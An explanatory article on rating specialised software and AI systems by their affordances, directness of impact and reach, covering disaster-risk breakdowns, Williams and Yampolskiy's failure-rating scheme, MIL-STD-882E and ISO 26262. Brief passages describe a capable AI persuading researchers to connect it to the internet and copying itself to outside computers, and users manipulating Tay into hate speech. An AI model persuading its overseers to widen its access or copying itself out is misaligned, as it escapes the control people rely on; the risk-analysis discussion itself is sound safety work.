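# Rating specialised AI systems by what they can affect: access, directness and reach as risk indicators

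## Why measured intelligence says little about the risk of a specialised system

A specialised system is software built for one task or a small family of tasks, whether or not it learns from data. Examples include the thermostat program that switches a boiler on and off, the program that buys and sells shares on an exchange, the controller that runs a pump at a waterworks and the algorithm that orders the posts in a social media feed. Such a program can be judged by how well it performs its task. Researchers in engineering, law and philosophy have also proposed judging it by what it can affect, including which machines or accounts it controls, whether its output takes effect directly or through a person, and how many people it affects. These risk indicators can rank systems in a very different order from a test of ability.

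Take a program that plays the board game Go better than any human. All it can output is a point on a board of 19 by 19 lines, and its worst mistake loses a game. Now take the controller that opens and closes a steam valve to hold a tank of liquid at a set temperature. A common choice for the job is a PID controller (the letters stand for proportional, integral and derivative), which amounts to one line of arithmetic. If e(t) is the gap between the wanted and the measured temperature at time t, the controller sets the valve opening u(t) to

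$$u(t) = K_p\,e(t) + K_i \int_0^t e(\tau)\,d\tau + K_d\,\frac{de(t)}{dt}$$

where the three K's are constants that an engineer has tuned. Suppose the temperature sensor sticks at a reading slightly below the target. The gap then never closes, the integral keeps growing, and the valve opens until it can open no further, however hot the tank has become. Nobody would call the formula intelligent, yet it can scald a worker or burst a vessel, and the Go program can do neither.

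Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, grade the autonomy of software on a scale from 0 to 3. PID controllers are at level 0, along with if-statements, and game-playing programs are at level 2, one step below humans and a hypothetical artificial general intelligence. The safeguards they recommend do not follow this ranking. They point out that robotic welding equipment has several layers of protection because it could injure an operator, not because its control program is complex. Most research systems need no elaborate measures, since they control nothing important and only scientists see their outputs. The significance of a fault also depends on where it occurs. When a genetic algorithm (a program that breeds solutions by repeated variation and selection) exploits a flaw in its simulator, the result is an amusing bug, but a similar bug in a self-driving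 car or an industrial controller is dangerous.

### The terms

An *affordance* is a resource or opportunity in a system's setting that the system can use to affect the world, such as a doorbell camera's Wi-Fi connection. An *actuator*, such as the motor of an automatic garage door, turns a system's output into a physical change. A *permission* is an authorisation to read, write, spend or trigger something in another system. For example, a customer who sets up a direct debit authorises the electricity company's billing program to take money from a bank account.

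In a report for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) distinguish affordances from permissions, which they define as the authorisations a system has to exercise its capabilities through the affordances available to it. If a budgeting app is linked to a bank account, for example, the link is the affordance, and the account holder decides separately whether the app may only read the balance or may also make payments. Stix and colleagues recommend first asking whether the task needs the affordance at all, and then limiting permissions to the minimum the task requires, a rule known in computer security as the principle of least privilege.

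The remaining terms describe what happens after a system produces an output. *Exposure* means the people, assets or functions that a system's errors can affect, and how often they could be affected. For the barrier arm of a car park, it is the drivers who pass underneath each day. *Reach* is the number of people whose information or choices a system shapes, and how often it does so. A weather app that sends a storm warning to a million phones every week has a large reach, even though it doesn't physically touch anyone. *Directness of impact* is the degree to which outputs take effect without a human deciding in between. Cruise control is more direct than satellite navigation because it changes the car's speed by itself, while a navigation device suggests a turn and the driver decides whether to make it.

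### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

These indicators measure different things, which a standard breakdown of risk helps to identify. The European Union's AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. *AI-Related Risk* (Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati, 2024) finds that definition insufficient for assessing and reducing AI risks, and borrows a finer analysis from the study of natural disasters. PreventionWeb's online guide *Understanding disaster risk* gives the usual definitions. A hazard is a process, phenomenon or human activity that may cause death, injury, damage or disruption. Exposure is the situation of people, buildings and other assets in places the hazard can strike. Vulnerability covers the characteristics that make them more susceptible to its impact. In Zanotti and colleagues' example of a volcano, the hazard is the eruption with its lava flows,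 the exposure is the number of people and buildings in its way, and the vulnerability depends on factors such as shelters and workable evacuation plans.

Zanotti and colleagues note that there is risk only when hazard, exposure and vulnerability are all present. The three behave like factors in a product, so if one is zero, the risk is zero. A Go program's hazard is close to zero, so a million spectators do not make it dangerous. But even a minimal hazard can lead to disastrous outcomes when exposure is high, which matters more for software that serves very large numbers of people. Zanotti and colleagues offer this decomposition to help choose countermeasures, not to replace the definition of risk by probability and severity. For instance, closing a weakened bridge to traffic reduces exposure but leaves the bridge just as weak.

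Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights*, divide risk into hazard, exposure, vulnerability and *response*, which covers the measures that counteract or mitigate a risk. They adapt this model from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and related literature, and apply it to a specialised system that assesses recidivism, the likelihood that an offender will commit further crimes. The hazards are the system's opacity and poor or misused training data, which can compound into discriminatory results. They identify legal principles, including equality and the right to a defence, as what is exposed to these hazards. Ethnicity, economic conditions and education make some people more vulnerable than others. The response consists of governance and deployment measures.

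Ferrigno and colleagues use these parts to reconstruct the two familiar components of risk, likelihood and severity. Likelihood rises with the hazards and falls with an effective response, while severity depends on the intensity of the hazard, the sensitivity of what is exposed and the vulnerability of those concerned. The example doesn't require an actuator, because the harm can occur entirely through a court's decisions.

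Set against the four parts, the indicators divide up like this:

| Indicator | Part of risk it estimates | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Affordances, actuators, permissions | Hazard: how much harm the system could set off | How often the system goes wrong |
| Exposure | Exposure | How badly each person or asset would suffer |
| Reach | Exposure, where effects run through information | Whether the information changes what people do |
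| Directness of impact | Response: whether a person can stop an output in time | Whether that person would notice the error |

The table omits vulnerability. Two dosing programs with the same pumps, permissions and number of patients would receive the same rating, even if one worked in an intensive care unit and the other in a clinic for healthy volunteers. The term also has no settled meaning. Unlike the disaster literature, *Towards Concrete and Connected AI Risk Assessment (C2AIRA)* (2023), a mapping study of existing frameworks, defines vulnerability as whatever makes the AI system and its related artefacts susceptible to the effects of a hazard. The steam valve's sticking sensor would be a vulnerability under that definition, but under PreventionWeb's it would be part of the hazard, and the vulnerable party would be the worker beside the tank.

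In this scheme, a specialised system's measured ability is mainly used to estimate the probability of error, which is part of the hazard. Zanotti and colleagues mention programs that detect skin cancer, perhaps more accurately than a doctor, but can still misdiagnose. A program's test score helps predict how often it will misdiagnose, but not how many patients a hospital will use it on or whether a doctor will check the result before treatment begins. Better scores may even increase the exposure if they lead more hospitals to buy the program.

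### What a system can do and what its setting lets it do

The hazard part needs a closer look, because the harm a system can set off depends both on the program and on its connections. Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, another work from Apollo Research, supply the distinction. They trace the effects of AI systems back to their causes and give affordances a place of their own in the chain, alongside the abilities of the system. A system's *absolute capabilities* are all the behaviours it could exhibit given any hypothetical set of affordances. Its *contextual capabilities* are those it could exhibit right now, with the affordances it has. Its *reachable capabilities* take in the contextual ones and add whatever the system could do with further affordances that it could obtain from its present position. As sets of possible behaviours,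 they nest:

$$\text{contextual} \subseteq \text{reachable} \subseteq \text{absolute}$$

Sharkey and colleagues illustrate the terms with two examples of language models. A chatbot whose files are in cold storage has the absolute capability to converse, but it has neither the contextual nor the reachable capability until someone loads and runs it. GPT-4 may be unable to add two six-digit numbers unaided, but if it has a web browser it can find an online calculator, so adding them is a reachable capability.

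An engineer can install the valve controller's PID formula on an aquarium heater or on the steam supply of a chemical reactor. The code and its absolute capabilities are the same in both cases, but in the second its contextual capabilities include overheating a reactor. Examining the code alone would not reveal this difference. Sharkey and colleagues call absolute capabilities and affordances "orthogonal", and hold that a system warrants more auditing as either increases. They therefore recommend an audit whenever someone proposes to expand a system's affordances, even if the system itself has not changed. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) also separates affordances from capabilities in a hazard taxonomy, which has further headings for domain knowledge and for the areas of life where effects appear.

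Their notion of an affordance is broad. It covers actuators and software interfaces, but also the "extent of system distribution", meaning the number of people a system interacts with and how far it is integrated into other systems, which is close to reach. A specialised system can have an enormous audience and no actuator, or the reverse, and a single score for affordances would not show an inspector which was the case.

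Sharkey and colleagues wrote about frontier systems, the most advanced general-purpose models, and set narrower applications aside. Their distinction between contextual and reachable capabilities also applies to specialised systems, and is simpler there in one respect. A pump controller cannot gain access to a second pump on its own, so its reachable capabilities are the same as its contextual ones. An inspector who has listed its connections therefore has a complete list of what it can act on, unless an intruder interferes. This is the main reason to think that ratings by access might work for specialised systems even if they fail for general ones.

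### "Power that we put directly in their control"

Williams and Yampolskiy wrote in 2021 that, with current AI technologies, the harm that AI does is "limited to power that we put directly in their control". They did not extend the claim to artificial general intelligence. The claim still holds for a specialised system such as a pump controller. It is doubtful for a general-purpose system with large reachable capabilities, because the operator may give it one affordance and find that it has acquired others.

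This holds only once someone has defined what counts as control. Williams and Yampolskiy describe several ways an output can act on the world. It may drive the actuators of a robot or a chemical plant, inform people who then decide, or pass through an information system, as when a social media bot replies to users. Even for physical systems, it is not obvious where to stop tracing the effects. Williams and Yampolskiy note that a chemical plant's program can be said to control a software signal, the controller's electrical output, the position of a valve, the flow of fluid through it, or a variable in the reaction downstream. Each description is legitimate and has its own consequences. An assessor who stops at the valve will record a part that costs little to replace, and could miss a possible explosion in the reaction.

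The word "directly" is harder to apply when a person must act on a system's output. A strict reading would exclude every such system, and the recidivism program would then control nothing. Williams and Yampolskiy read the word more loosely. They warn that a program able to act only on social media might seem to have no potential for damage, although losses of reputation and information quality have real effects. The recommender system, an algorithm that selects and orders the items each user sees, is the hard case because in the narrow sense it controls only the order of a list.

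It may not be possible to rate access without also rating ability. Stix and colleagues focus on deployment context, affordances and permissions because the role of capabilities and propensities in a loss of control is still poorly understood, whereas an operator can restrict a permission today. But Sharkey and colleagues describe a dangerous system whose only outlet is a terminal through which it exchanges text with researchers. If it is able enough, it may persuade them to connect it to the internet, in which case a rating based on the terminal alone would have been far too low. They add that access and ability may not vary independently among very capable systems, because these are more likely both to attract thieves and to copy themselves to outside computers.

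Listing what a specialised controller can act on shows the most harm it could do by itself, but not how often it will come near that limit. Williams and Yampolskiy give the example of bursting, a fault that arose when engineers began to replace fixed controllers with adaptive ones, which keep re-estimating their model of the plant. While the plant runs steadily, the measurements vary too little to determine the model's coefficients, so the coefficients drift. After a long spell of good behaviour, the controller suddenly starts to oscillate. The oscillation supplies richer data, the estimates recover, and the plant settles until the next burst. Designers could not predict the fault, because it appeared only when the controller was running the real plant. A rating based on actuators, permissions and people nearby would give a fixed and an adaptive controller on the same valve the same score,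 though only the adaptive one has estimates that can drift and cause bursting.

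## Scoring a system by what it controls and the worst damage it could do

Williams and Yampolskiy built a scheme for rating a system before it fails. An analyst lists the things the system's output can affect and estimates the worst damage possible through each. The analyst then records how easily people could step in and how far a fault might spread through the surrounding plant or network. The result is a set of labels rather than a total score, and certain labels require certain safeguards. The format comes from Peter Scott and Yampolskiy's *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* (2019), which sorts past failures. Because the newer scheme is used before there is any damage to examine, it has to describe the system's surroundings as well as its software.

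### Coupling and complexity

Much of the scheme comes from normal accident theory, which the sociologist Charles Perrow set out in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes that he wrote it partly in response to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant. Perrow argued that some systems will have a serious accident if they run for long enough, because of how their parts interact. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) describes failure, on this view, as one of the system's possible behaviours, and one that its designers would probably have removed if they had foreseen it.

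Perrow's argument depends on coupling and complexity. Coupling is how densely and how strongly the parts of a system are connected. In a tightly coupled system, a fault in one part soon reaches others. Interactions are linear if a few observations let you predict what will happen next, and complex if behaviour can change suddenly. A row of dominoes is tightly coupled because each one knocks over the next, but its interactions are linear because the outcome is easy to predict. When a system is both tightly coupled and complex, operators may not understand events in time to act. At Three Mile Island, for example, conflicting readings from two pressure gauges added to the confusion.

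Not everyone accepts that such accidents are inevitable. *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018) describes how Todd LaPorte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and their collaborators responded by studying organisations that run high-risk technology and avoid accidents. According to *ARCHES*, Perrow himself attributed the Bhopal chemical leak, the Challenger explosion and the Chernobyl accident to serious managerial failures rather than treating them as normal accidents.

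Williams and Yampolskiy adopt a reconciliation by Samir Shrivastava and colleagues, in which an organisation may be reliable for years while its staff gradually drift away from written procedures. When an emergency then forces everyone to work closely together, they are no longer ready. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) describes a similar drift, in which an unsafe practice comes to seem normal because no disaster has followed. A risk rating can therefore go out of date even though the machine has not changed.

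### Listing targets and imagining an adversary

The analyst first lists *targets*, the things the output can affect. In the chemical plant mentioned earlier, these range from the software signal to the downstream reaction. Williams and Yampolskiy advise choosing targets at very different scales and scoring each one separately.

For each target, the analyst estimates the maximum damage by imagining that a hostile person controls the component and is trying to do as much harm as possible. For a steam valve, the analyst considers what a saboteur could do with it, rather than how often its sensor sticks. The estimate covers injuries and other harms as well as financial losses. Williams and Yampolskiy use a human adversary because the true worst case would be "unimaginably unlikely" or would require a superhuman intelligence.

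They treat the figure as an upper limit and expect accidents to do much less harm in almost every case. Most failures are not malicious. They found some degree of malicious intent in only eight of the 92 incidents then listed in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures.

The cap is hard to estimate, as their example of a cooling component in a nuclear plant shows. One analyst might put the worst outcome at a lost day of production, because a backup system would take over. Another might assume that the backup also fails and the reactor core is lost. A third might add a failure of the containment building, with harm to millions of people nearby. Williams and Yampolskiy define maximum damage as what the component could do "in isolation", which favours the first answer. But a true cap would have to allow for several failures at once, the kind of accident Perrow warned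 about. They call the figure only a rough estimate of how much power the software has over the system, and the system over its environment.

### Whether anyone could step in

The analyst also records four indicators of whether operators could intervene in time:

- *Time delay* is how long an output takes to have a significant effect on the target. An order of magnitude is enough, such as seconds, hours or days.
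- *Observability* runs from 0, for a complete black box, to 5, for a system whose relevant workings anyone can easily understand.
- *Human attention* is how much time operators spend monitoring the system when nothing seems wrong, or how long they leave it between checks.
- *Correctability* runs from 0, for a failure that nobody can correct, to 5, for one that is trivial to correct. It is high if operators can switch the system off without disruption, or if a backup can quickly take over.

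These indicators depend on one another. For example, a delay between steps helps only if someone is watching. On an assembly line, an operator has at least a few seconds between steps and can see a problem developing. In automated share trading, an operator doesn't have that time and can't see the problem developing.

Automation can also make the human indicators worse. Williams and Yampolskiy point out that operators of highly automated systems pay less attention and understand the system less well. For instance, if a self-driving system fails, a driver who is out of practice suddenly has to take the wheel. A more dependable system could therefore leave people less able to handle its rare failures.

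### The two tables

The accident-risk table combines coupling with the complexity of interactions. Williams and Yampolskiy adapted it from Shrivastava and colleagues, and it originally comes from a chart by Perrow.

| Coupling | Linear interactions | Moderate interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Medium | High | Catastrophic |
| Medium | Low | Medium | High |
| Low | Low | Low | Medium |

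Chemical plants, space missions and nuclear power plants belong in the top right corner, and most manufacturing in the bottom left. Dams are tightly coupled but linear, and universities are complex but loosely coupled, so both are rated medium.

Williams and Yampolskiy describe the result both as the risk of a system accident and as its severity. The first description fits better, because the inputs indicate how easily events could spread and become incomprehensible. They don't indicate how many people would suffer, so a "catastrophic" rating does not mean that anyone could die.

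The damage table uses energy level and knowledge gap to estimate harm to people. Energy level is the energy available to the system or produced by it. Household appliances and computers rate low, transport systems and small factories medium, and nuclear power and space travel high. The knowledge gap is the difference between how well people understand a technology and how widely they use it. It is small for a mature technology with trained operators and large for an experimental one already in production.

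| Energy level | Low knowledge gap | Medium knowledge gap | High knowledge gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | H3 | H3 | C4 |
| Medium | M3 | M3 | H4 |
| Low | L2 | L2 | M4 |

The letter stands for low, medium, high or catastrophic damage. The number shows how far removed the potential victims are from the system, with 1 for operators, 2 for other staff and users, 3 for unrelated bystanders and 4 for future generations. H3 therefore means high damage that could reach bystanders.

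The columns for low and medium knowledge gaps are identical, so choosing between them does not change the rating. Energy largely determines the letter, and a high knowledge gap raises it by one step. Because computers count as low-energy systems, software that acts only through information can receive only L2 or M4, whatever people do with that information.

### A robot vacuum and a chatbot

Williams and Yampolskiy apply the scheme to the navigation program of a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner. They score its movement around the home and the cleanliness of the floor as separate targets. They also score Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 for light conversation. Users manipulated Tay into producing hate speech.

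| | Vacuum: movement | Vacuum: clean floor | Tay: tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time delay | Seconds | Seconds | Seconds |
| Observability | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Human attention | Every few weeks | Every few weeks | Minutes |
| Correctability | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Maximum damage | $200 | $0 | Reputation loss |
| Coupling | Medium | Low | High |
| Interactions | Moderate | Linear | Complex |
| Accident risk | Medium | Low | Catastrophic |
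| Energy level | Low | Low | Low |
| Knowledge gap | Low | Low | Medium |
| Damage to others | L2 | L2 | L2 |

An adversary who controlled the vacuum's movement could knock over some furniture, or destroy the robot by driving it downstairs or into water, which is the basis for the $200 figure. Coupling is medium because the robot constantly senses and maps its surroundings, so moving a chair may change its route. Interactions are moderate because the owner may not understand the route or why the robot gets stuck. In the accident-risk table, medium coupling and moderate interactions give a medium risk. The vacuum is rated L2, or low damage to users, because it is a household appliance built from well-understood technology.

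The floor scores lower on accident risk because dirt builds up slowly and predictably, and the worst result is inconvenience. If the robot fails, the owner can reset it, replace it or clean by hand, so correctability is 5.

Tay's accident risk is catastrophic because interactions on a social network are highly coupled and highly complex. But its energy level is low because it transmits only data, and its knowledge gap is medium because companies had deployed chatbots on a large scale only a few times. Tay therefore scores L2 in the damage table, which is also the score for a dirty floor.

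A system can have a high accident risk and still do little damage, just as a long row of dominoes may be almost certain to fall and still hurt nobody. But Tay's L2 rating reflects how little energy Tay used, and the harm done by hate speech doesn't depend on energy, so the rating doesn't show that the damage was low. Williams and Yampolskiy call Tay's damage potential "high" when they recommend safeguards, which they can do because their safeguard rule relies on the maximum damage an adversary could do, not on the damage table. Even there, they enter only Microsoft's loss of reputation and leave out the harm to the people the tweets insulted.

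Rating the knowledge gap as high would not solve the problem, because it would move Tay to M4, a rating that extends to future generations. The table has no cell for low damage to bystanders, which might describe the harm to people who were insulted without ever using the chatbot.

The problem also extends beyond speech. Williams and Yampolskiy score HAL 9000, the spaceship computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. They put the maximum damage from HAL's control of life support at $10 billion and four lives, yet the damage table gives it L2 because life support is a low-energy, well-understood technology. A battery-powered drug pump would presumably get L2 for the same reasons, although an overdose can kill.

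### From scores to safeguards

Williams and Yampolskiy call the damage an adversary could do "decisive" in whether a system needs safeguards. A target with high damage potential should have human oversight and conventional safeguards that don't rely on AI. This applies even to very simple programs if they control something dangerous. For example, a tank of hot liquid under a PID controller might have a mechanical relief valve that opens under excess pressure whatever the controller does.

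The other scores trigger rules of their own:

| Score | Recommended safeguard |
|---|---|
| Very short time delay, with poor observability or attention | A monitoring protocol or oversight component, unless the effects are trivial |
| Low correctability, and operators cannot take the system offline | A backup system that does not use AI |
| Medium or higher accident risk | Less complexity around the component, and more centralised control |
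| Significant possible damage to bystanders or future generations | An ethics committee, as a condition of continued operation |

The ethics committee is there because bystanders and future people cannot distance themselves from the risk, and may not even know about it.

Williams and Yampolskiy grade the software itself from 0 to 3 on its autonomy, the complexity of its goals, its potential to escape confinement and its resemblance to a human. If any of these four scores reaches 2, they recommend training staff in the hazards, creating an ethics board and treating the software as a weak human adversary in cybersecurity. At level 3, they recommend isolating it from other networks and consulting safety experts.

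The vacuum scores 0 on all four of these scales, but its medium accident risk still triggers the rule about complexity and control, so Williams and Yampolskiy recommend the Wi-Fi connection and mapping interface that some models offer. That seems like a lot of attention for a machine they think can do $200 of damage. The connection also adds coupling, which they define to include sending data to another component.

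Centralised control has a similar drawback in larger systems. Under normal accident theory, it reduces complexity but increases coupling. If a complex, loosely coupled system becomes linear and tightly coupled, its accident risk stays at medium. Williams and Yampolskiy acknowledge that safety measures can make accidents more likely for this kind of reason. To lower the rating, an engineer would have to simplify the system without coupling its parts more tightly.

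They recommend that a person check each of Tay's tweets before it is posted, which they believe would have kept the incident from the public. Microsoft had given Tay scripted responses for controversial topics, but had too little human oversight to catch the hate speech before users saw it. They also recommend an ethics board, because Tay scored 2 for autonomy. The L2 rating does not trigger one, because it does not cover harm to bystanders. A simple program with no human persona could have posted the same insults from a fixed list without triggering the recommendation, so in this case the scheme relies on the type of software to catch a harm that its damage table misses.

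### The accident they had not expected

In a footnote to the vacuum example, Williams and Yampolskiy report that a similar robot became tangled in the hair of someone sleeping on the floor, who was in pain and needed paramedics to remove it. They concede that this was more harm than they had thought such a robot could do.

The victim, a 52-year-old woman in Changwon, South Korea, escaped serious injury, according to TimesLIVE's *Robocleaner 'attacks' woman* (2015). She told a television network that she had looked for the power switch but the machine kept running, CBS News reported in *Woman rescued from vacuum-bot attack*. Four firefighters came to help. According to the footnote, the accident happened after the section was written, but the TimesLIVE report appeared six years before the 2021 paper. A search of old news stories could have corrected the estimate.

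The accident does not refute the idea of imagining an adversary, because someone who controlled the robot's movement could have steered it towards a sleeping person's head. Williams and Yampolskiy thought of stairs, water and very small pets, but not of this. The estimate of maximum damage therefore covers only the harms the analyst thinks of, and calling it a cap overstates its reliability.

In hindsight, the correctability score of 5 makes sense for replacing a faulty robot, but not for freeing a person who is caught in one and can't switch it off. The risk also depends on how often people are within the machine's range, which the scheme doesn't score separately. TimesLIVE pointed out that sitting and sleeping on the floor are common in South Korea, so the same robot may be more likely to come into contact with someone's hair there than in a country where people sleep in raised beds.

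### Where the system ends

Scores also depend on where the analyst draws the line between the software, the system and its environment. Perrow's definition of an accident relies on the boundaries between parts, units and subsystems, though he accepted that people could argue endlessly about them. As OODA Loop's *ai accidents framework from the georgetown university cset* summarises it, damage to a part or unit is an incident, while damage to a subsystem or the whole system is an accident. A burst boiler could be an accident to someone who treats the heating plant as the system, and an incident to someone who treats the boiler as one unit of a large factory.

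The effect on the scores can be large. Suppose two analysts rate the controller of a valve that feeds a chemical reactor. One considers only the valve, finds a loosely coupled, linear, low-energy and well-understood device, and gives the controller a low accident risk and L2. The other considers the reaction, finds a tightly coupled, complex, high-energy process, and gives the controller a catastrophic accident risk and H3, even with a low knowledge gap.

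Williams and Yampolskiy recommend repeating the analysis with different dividing lines, which would show both sets of scores. They admit that choosing the most relevant dividing line takes "some intuition". A cautious analyst could use the highest score, but this might repeat the problem in the nuclear example, where each further failure that someone imagines raises the estimated damage.

The number of copies creates another boundary problem. The $200 is an estimate for one vacuum. If a manufacturer could update a million of them from one server, an adversary who controlled the server could do $200 million of damage at the same rate. The estimate is therefore a million times higher if the component is defined as the software that all the vacuums share rather than one vacuum's navigation program.

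### Later work

Williams and Yampolskiy believe their scheme balances rigidity and subjectivity, but they ask others to apply it to real systems to find out where it helps. Their examples show how to fill in the tables, but not that two analysts would fill them in the same way or that systems with worse scores have worse accidents.

Later work has mainly used the theory behind the scheme. *Viewpoint: Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?* applies and extends Perrow's framework to AI, and argues that AI systems are already highly complex and becoming more so. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) uses normal accident theory to separate isolated failures, where the harm matches the underlying fault, from system failures, where it does not. One of its examples is a social media algorithm that selects posts by how likely users are to engage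 with them, and may contribute to social polarisation. As in Tay's case, the harm arises from interactions among many people and does not depend on a large release of energy.

No published study seems to have tested the scheme's scores against accident records. The AI Incident Database would be a reasonable place to start. Several analysts could score systems from a description of their design and setting, before reading what went wrong. Comparing their scores would show how closely the analysts agreed, and the incident reports would show how often the harm exceeded the maximum they had estimated.

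## Control over physical machinery and infrastructure

Engineers who build weapons, cars and aircraft have their own methods for rating dangerous software, some of them older than Williams and Yampolskiy's scheme. These methods depend on *control authority*, which is how far and how fast a system can move the thing it controls, and how easily someone can override it. A lane-keeping program that can turn a car's front wheels by two degrees has less authority than one that can turn them by thirty. Either program has less authority if the driver can overpower its motor by hand.

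The US Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E System Safety* (2012) covers military systems, equipment and infrastructure. Analysts who follow it rate most hazards by the severity and probability of a possible accident. For software, they replace probability with the program's degree of control over the hardware, because most programs serve a single application and engineers cannot estimate their reliability from past failures as they would for a pump. *Assessing the Software Control Autonomy of System Functions in Safety-Critical Systems* (Tran, Tran and Tran, 2022) calls this use of control a unique feature of the standard.

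Some analysts still need a probability for a fault tree, a diagram that works back from an accident to the failures that could combine to cause it. Slides from the NDIA, an American defence industry association, quote a military handbook that sets the probability of a software error at 1 unless analysis supports a lower figure. At a probability of 1, the analyst assumes the software will fail and checks whether anything else would prevent the accident.

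### The five control categories

The standard sorts each software function into one of five categories:

| Category | What the software does | What could prevent an accident |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls potentially hazardous hardware | Nothing can safely detect a fault and step in beforehand |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls such hardware, or displays information on which an operator must act immediately | Independent safeguards, or the operator, have time to act |
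| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that a person or another system must complete, or supplies information for critical decisions | Several independent backups cover each hazardous condition |
| 4. Influential | Supplies safety information that helps an operator decide | The operator does not need to act on it to avoid an accident |
| 5. No safety impact | Neither controls hazardous hardware nor supplies or carries safety information | Not applicable |

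The military standard uses "autonomous" in an unusual sense. A PID controller is in its most autonomous category if nothing can stop it in time, while Williams and Yampolskiy put PID controllers at the bottom of their autonomy scale. The standard's notes mention complexity, such as parallel processors and multiple interfaces in category 1, but not learning, planning or how well the program performs its task.

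The analyst combines the category with the severity of the worst accident to which the function could contribute. An accident is catastrophic if it could cause a death, a permanent total disability, irreversible and significant environmental damage, or a loss of at least $10 million. Critical accidents include those that could put three or more people in hospital or cost at least $1 million. A marginal accident might cause an injury that keeps someone off work for a day, and a negligible one does less than that. The combination gives a software criticality index, where a lower number demands more work:

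| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Each index has a *level of rigour*, the minimum work that developers must do to gain confidence in the software. At index 1, they analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and run in-depth safety tests. Index 2 drops the code analysis, and index 3 also drops the design analysis. Index 4 requires only safety-specific testing, and index 5 requires no safety work.

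If the tasks for index 1 are incomplete, the developers must record the software's contribution to risk as high, even if nobody has found a fault. For indices 2, 3 and 4, the ratings are serious, medium and low. The program manager then decides whether to pay for the missing work or seek formal acceptance of the risk.

The Department of Defense standard warns that the matrix is not an assessment of risk. A thoroughly checked autonomous program can be very safe and still have an index of 1, because the index measures how much checking the program needs. The matrix also captures little about how many people are exposed. A single death is enough for the top severity category, so a program that could kill one sailor is in the same column as one that could poison a city.

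### One function, rated twice

Suppose a program on a warship calculates how far to open a heated tank's steam valve, and a burst tank could kill someone. The severity of a burst is then catastrophic.

If the program moves the valve itself, and the tank could burst before anyone detected the fault and stepped in, the program is in category 1. Its index is 1, and the developers must examine everything down to the code. Adding an independent safety mechanism, such as a mechanical relief valve, could move the program to category 2. The mechanism would make the ship safer, but the index would still be 1, because both categories have the same entry in the catastrophic column.

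The same program might instead only display a recommended opening, leaving an engineer to turn the valve by hand. If other equipment keeps the tank safe whatever the engineer does with the recommendation, the program is in category 4. The index rises to 3, and the developers no longer need to analyse the design or code, even though the formula and the accident that worries the analyst are the same.

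However, removing the program's control of the valve does not guarantee an easier rating. If the engineer must act on a warning immediately, and a late or missing warning would let the tank burst, the display is in category 2 and has an index of 1, the same index as the autonomous controller. If the display supplies information for critical decisions but has several independent backups, it is in category 3 and has an index of 2. A program that only advises on a catastrophic function can therefore have an index of 1, 2 or 3, depending on how much the crew rely on it.

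The definition of category 4 is also slightly inconsistent with the matrix. It refers to "safety-related" information, which the standard elsewhere restricts to marginal and negligible accidents. On a strict reading, an influential function could never be in the catastrophic column, yet the matrix has an entry for it there.

The 2012 text is no longer the latest edition. GlobalSpec's catalogue entry *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023) lists a version dated 27 September 2023 as current. In their Pentagon presentation *MIL-STD-882E*, DeLuca and Vega (2024) link this change to a wider effort to reduce civilian harm and report that a technical group found 62 gaps in the standard. A full revision, MIL-STD-882F, would follow only if a joint working group recommended it and the Defense Standardization Council approved it.

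### Severity, exposure and controllability on the road

Carmakers use ISO 26262, an international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. The analyst imagines a malfunction in a particular driving situation and gives three scores:

- *Severity* runs from S0, for no injuries, to S3, for life-threatening or fatal ones.
- *Exposure* runs from E0, for a situation so unlikely that the analyst can ignore it, to E4, for one that arises on almost every drive.
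- *Controllability* runs from C0, for a malfunction that people can generally control, to C3, for one that drivers and others at risk could hardly control or could not control at all.

The scores determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL, which runs from A to D. Level D carries the strictest development requirements. ISO 26262 presents the combinations in a table, but when no score is zero, the table follows a simple sum:

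| S + E + C | Result |
|---|---|
| 10 | ASIL D |
| 9 | ASIL C |
| 8 | ASIL B |
| 7 | ASIL A |
| 6 or less | Ordinary quality management |

If any score is zero, the function needs no ASIL. This resembles the rule that there is no risk unless hazard, exposure and vulnerability are all present.

A fault that locks the steering at motorway speed could cause a fatal crash (S3), the driver could do almost nothing (C3), and motorway driving is common (E4). The sum is 10, so the steering function needs ASIL D. If the fault were dangerous only while the car was towing a trailer, and the analyst scored towing as E2, the sum would be 8 and the result ASIL B, because the crash would be just as severe but the dangerous situation would arise less often.

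Exposure in ISO 26262 therefore means how often the vehicle is in a situation where the malfunction would be hazardous. It does not measure how often the malfunction occurs or how many people it could injure. Analysts applying the standard must also ignore the number of vehicles that have the function, so a steering program in ten million cars gets the same exposure score as one in a hundred prototypes if people drive them in the same way. In a study of volcanic risk, by contrast, exposure would rise as more people moved onto the slope.

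Controllability is closer to the military's control categories, since both depend on whether someone could prevent the accident. But the two ratings can't be converted directly, because under ISO 26262 the analyst rates a function without counting its internal safety mechanisms, whereas in the military standard independent safeguards help to determine the category. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) describes how to apply the road vehicle standard in a military environment, partly because the military standard gives little detail on how to reduce risks of different levels.

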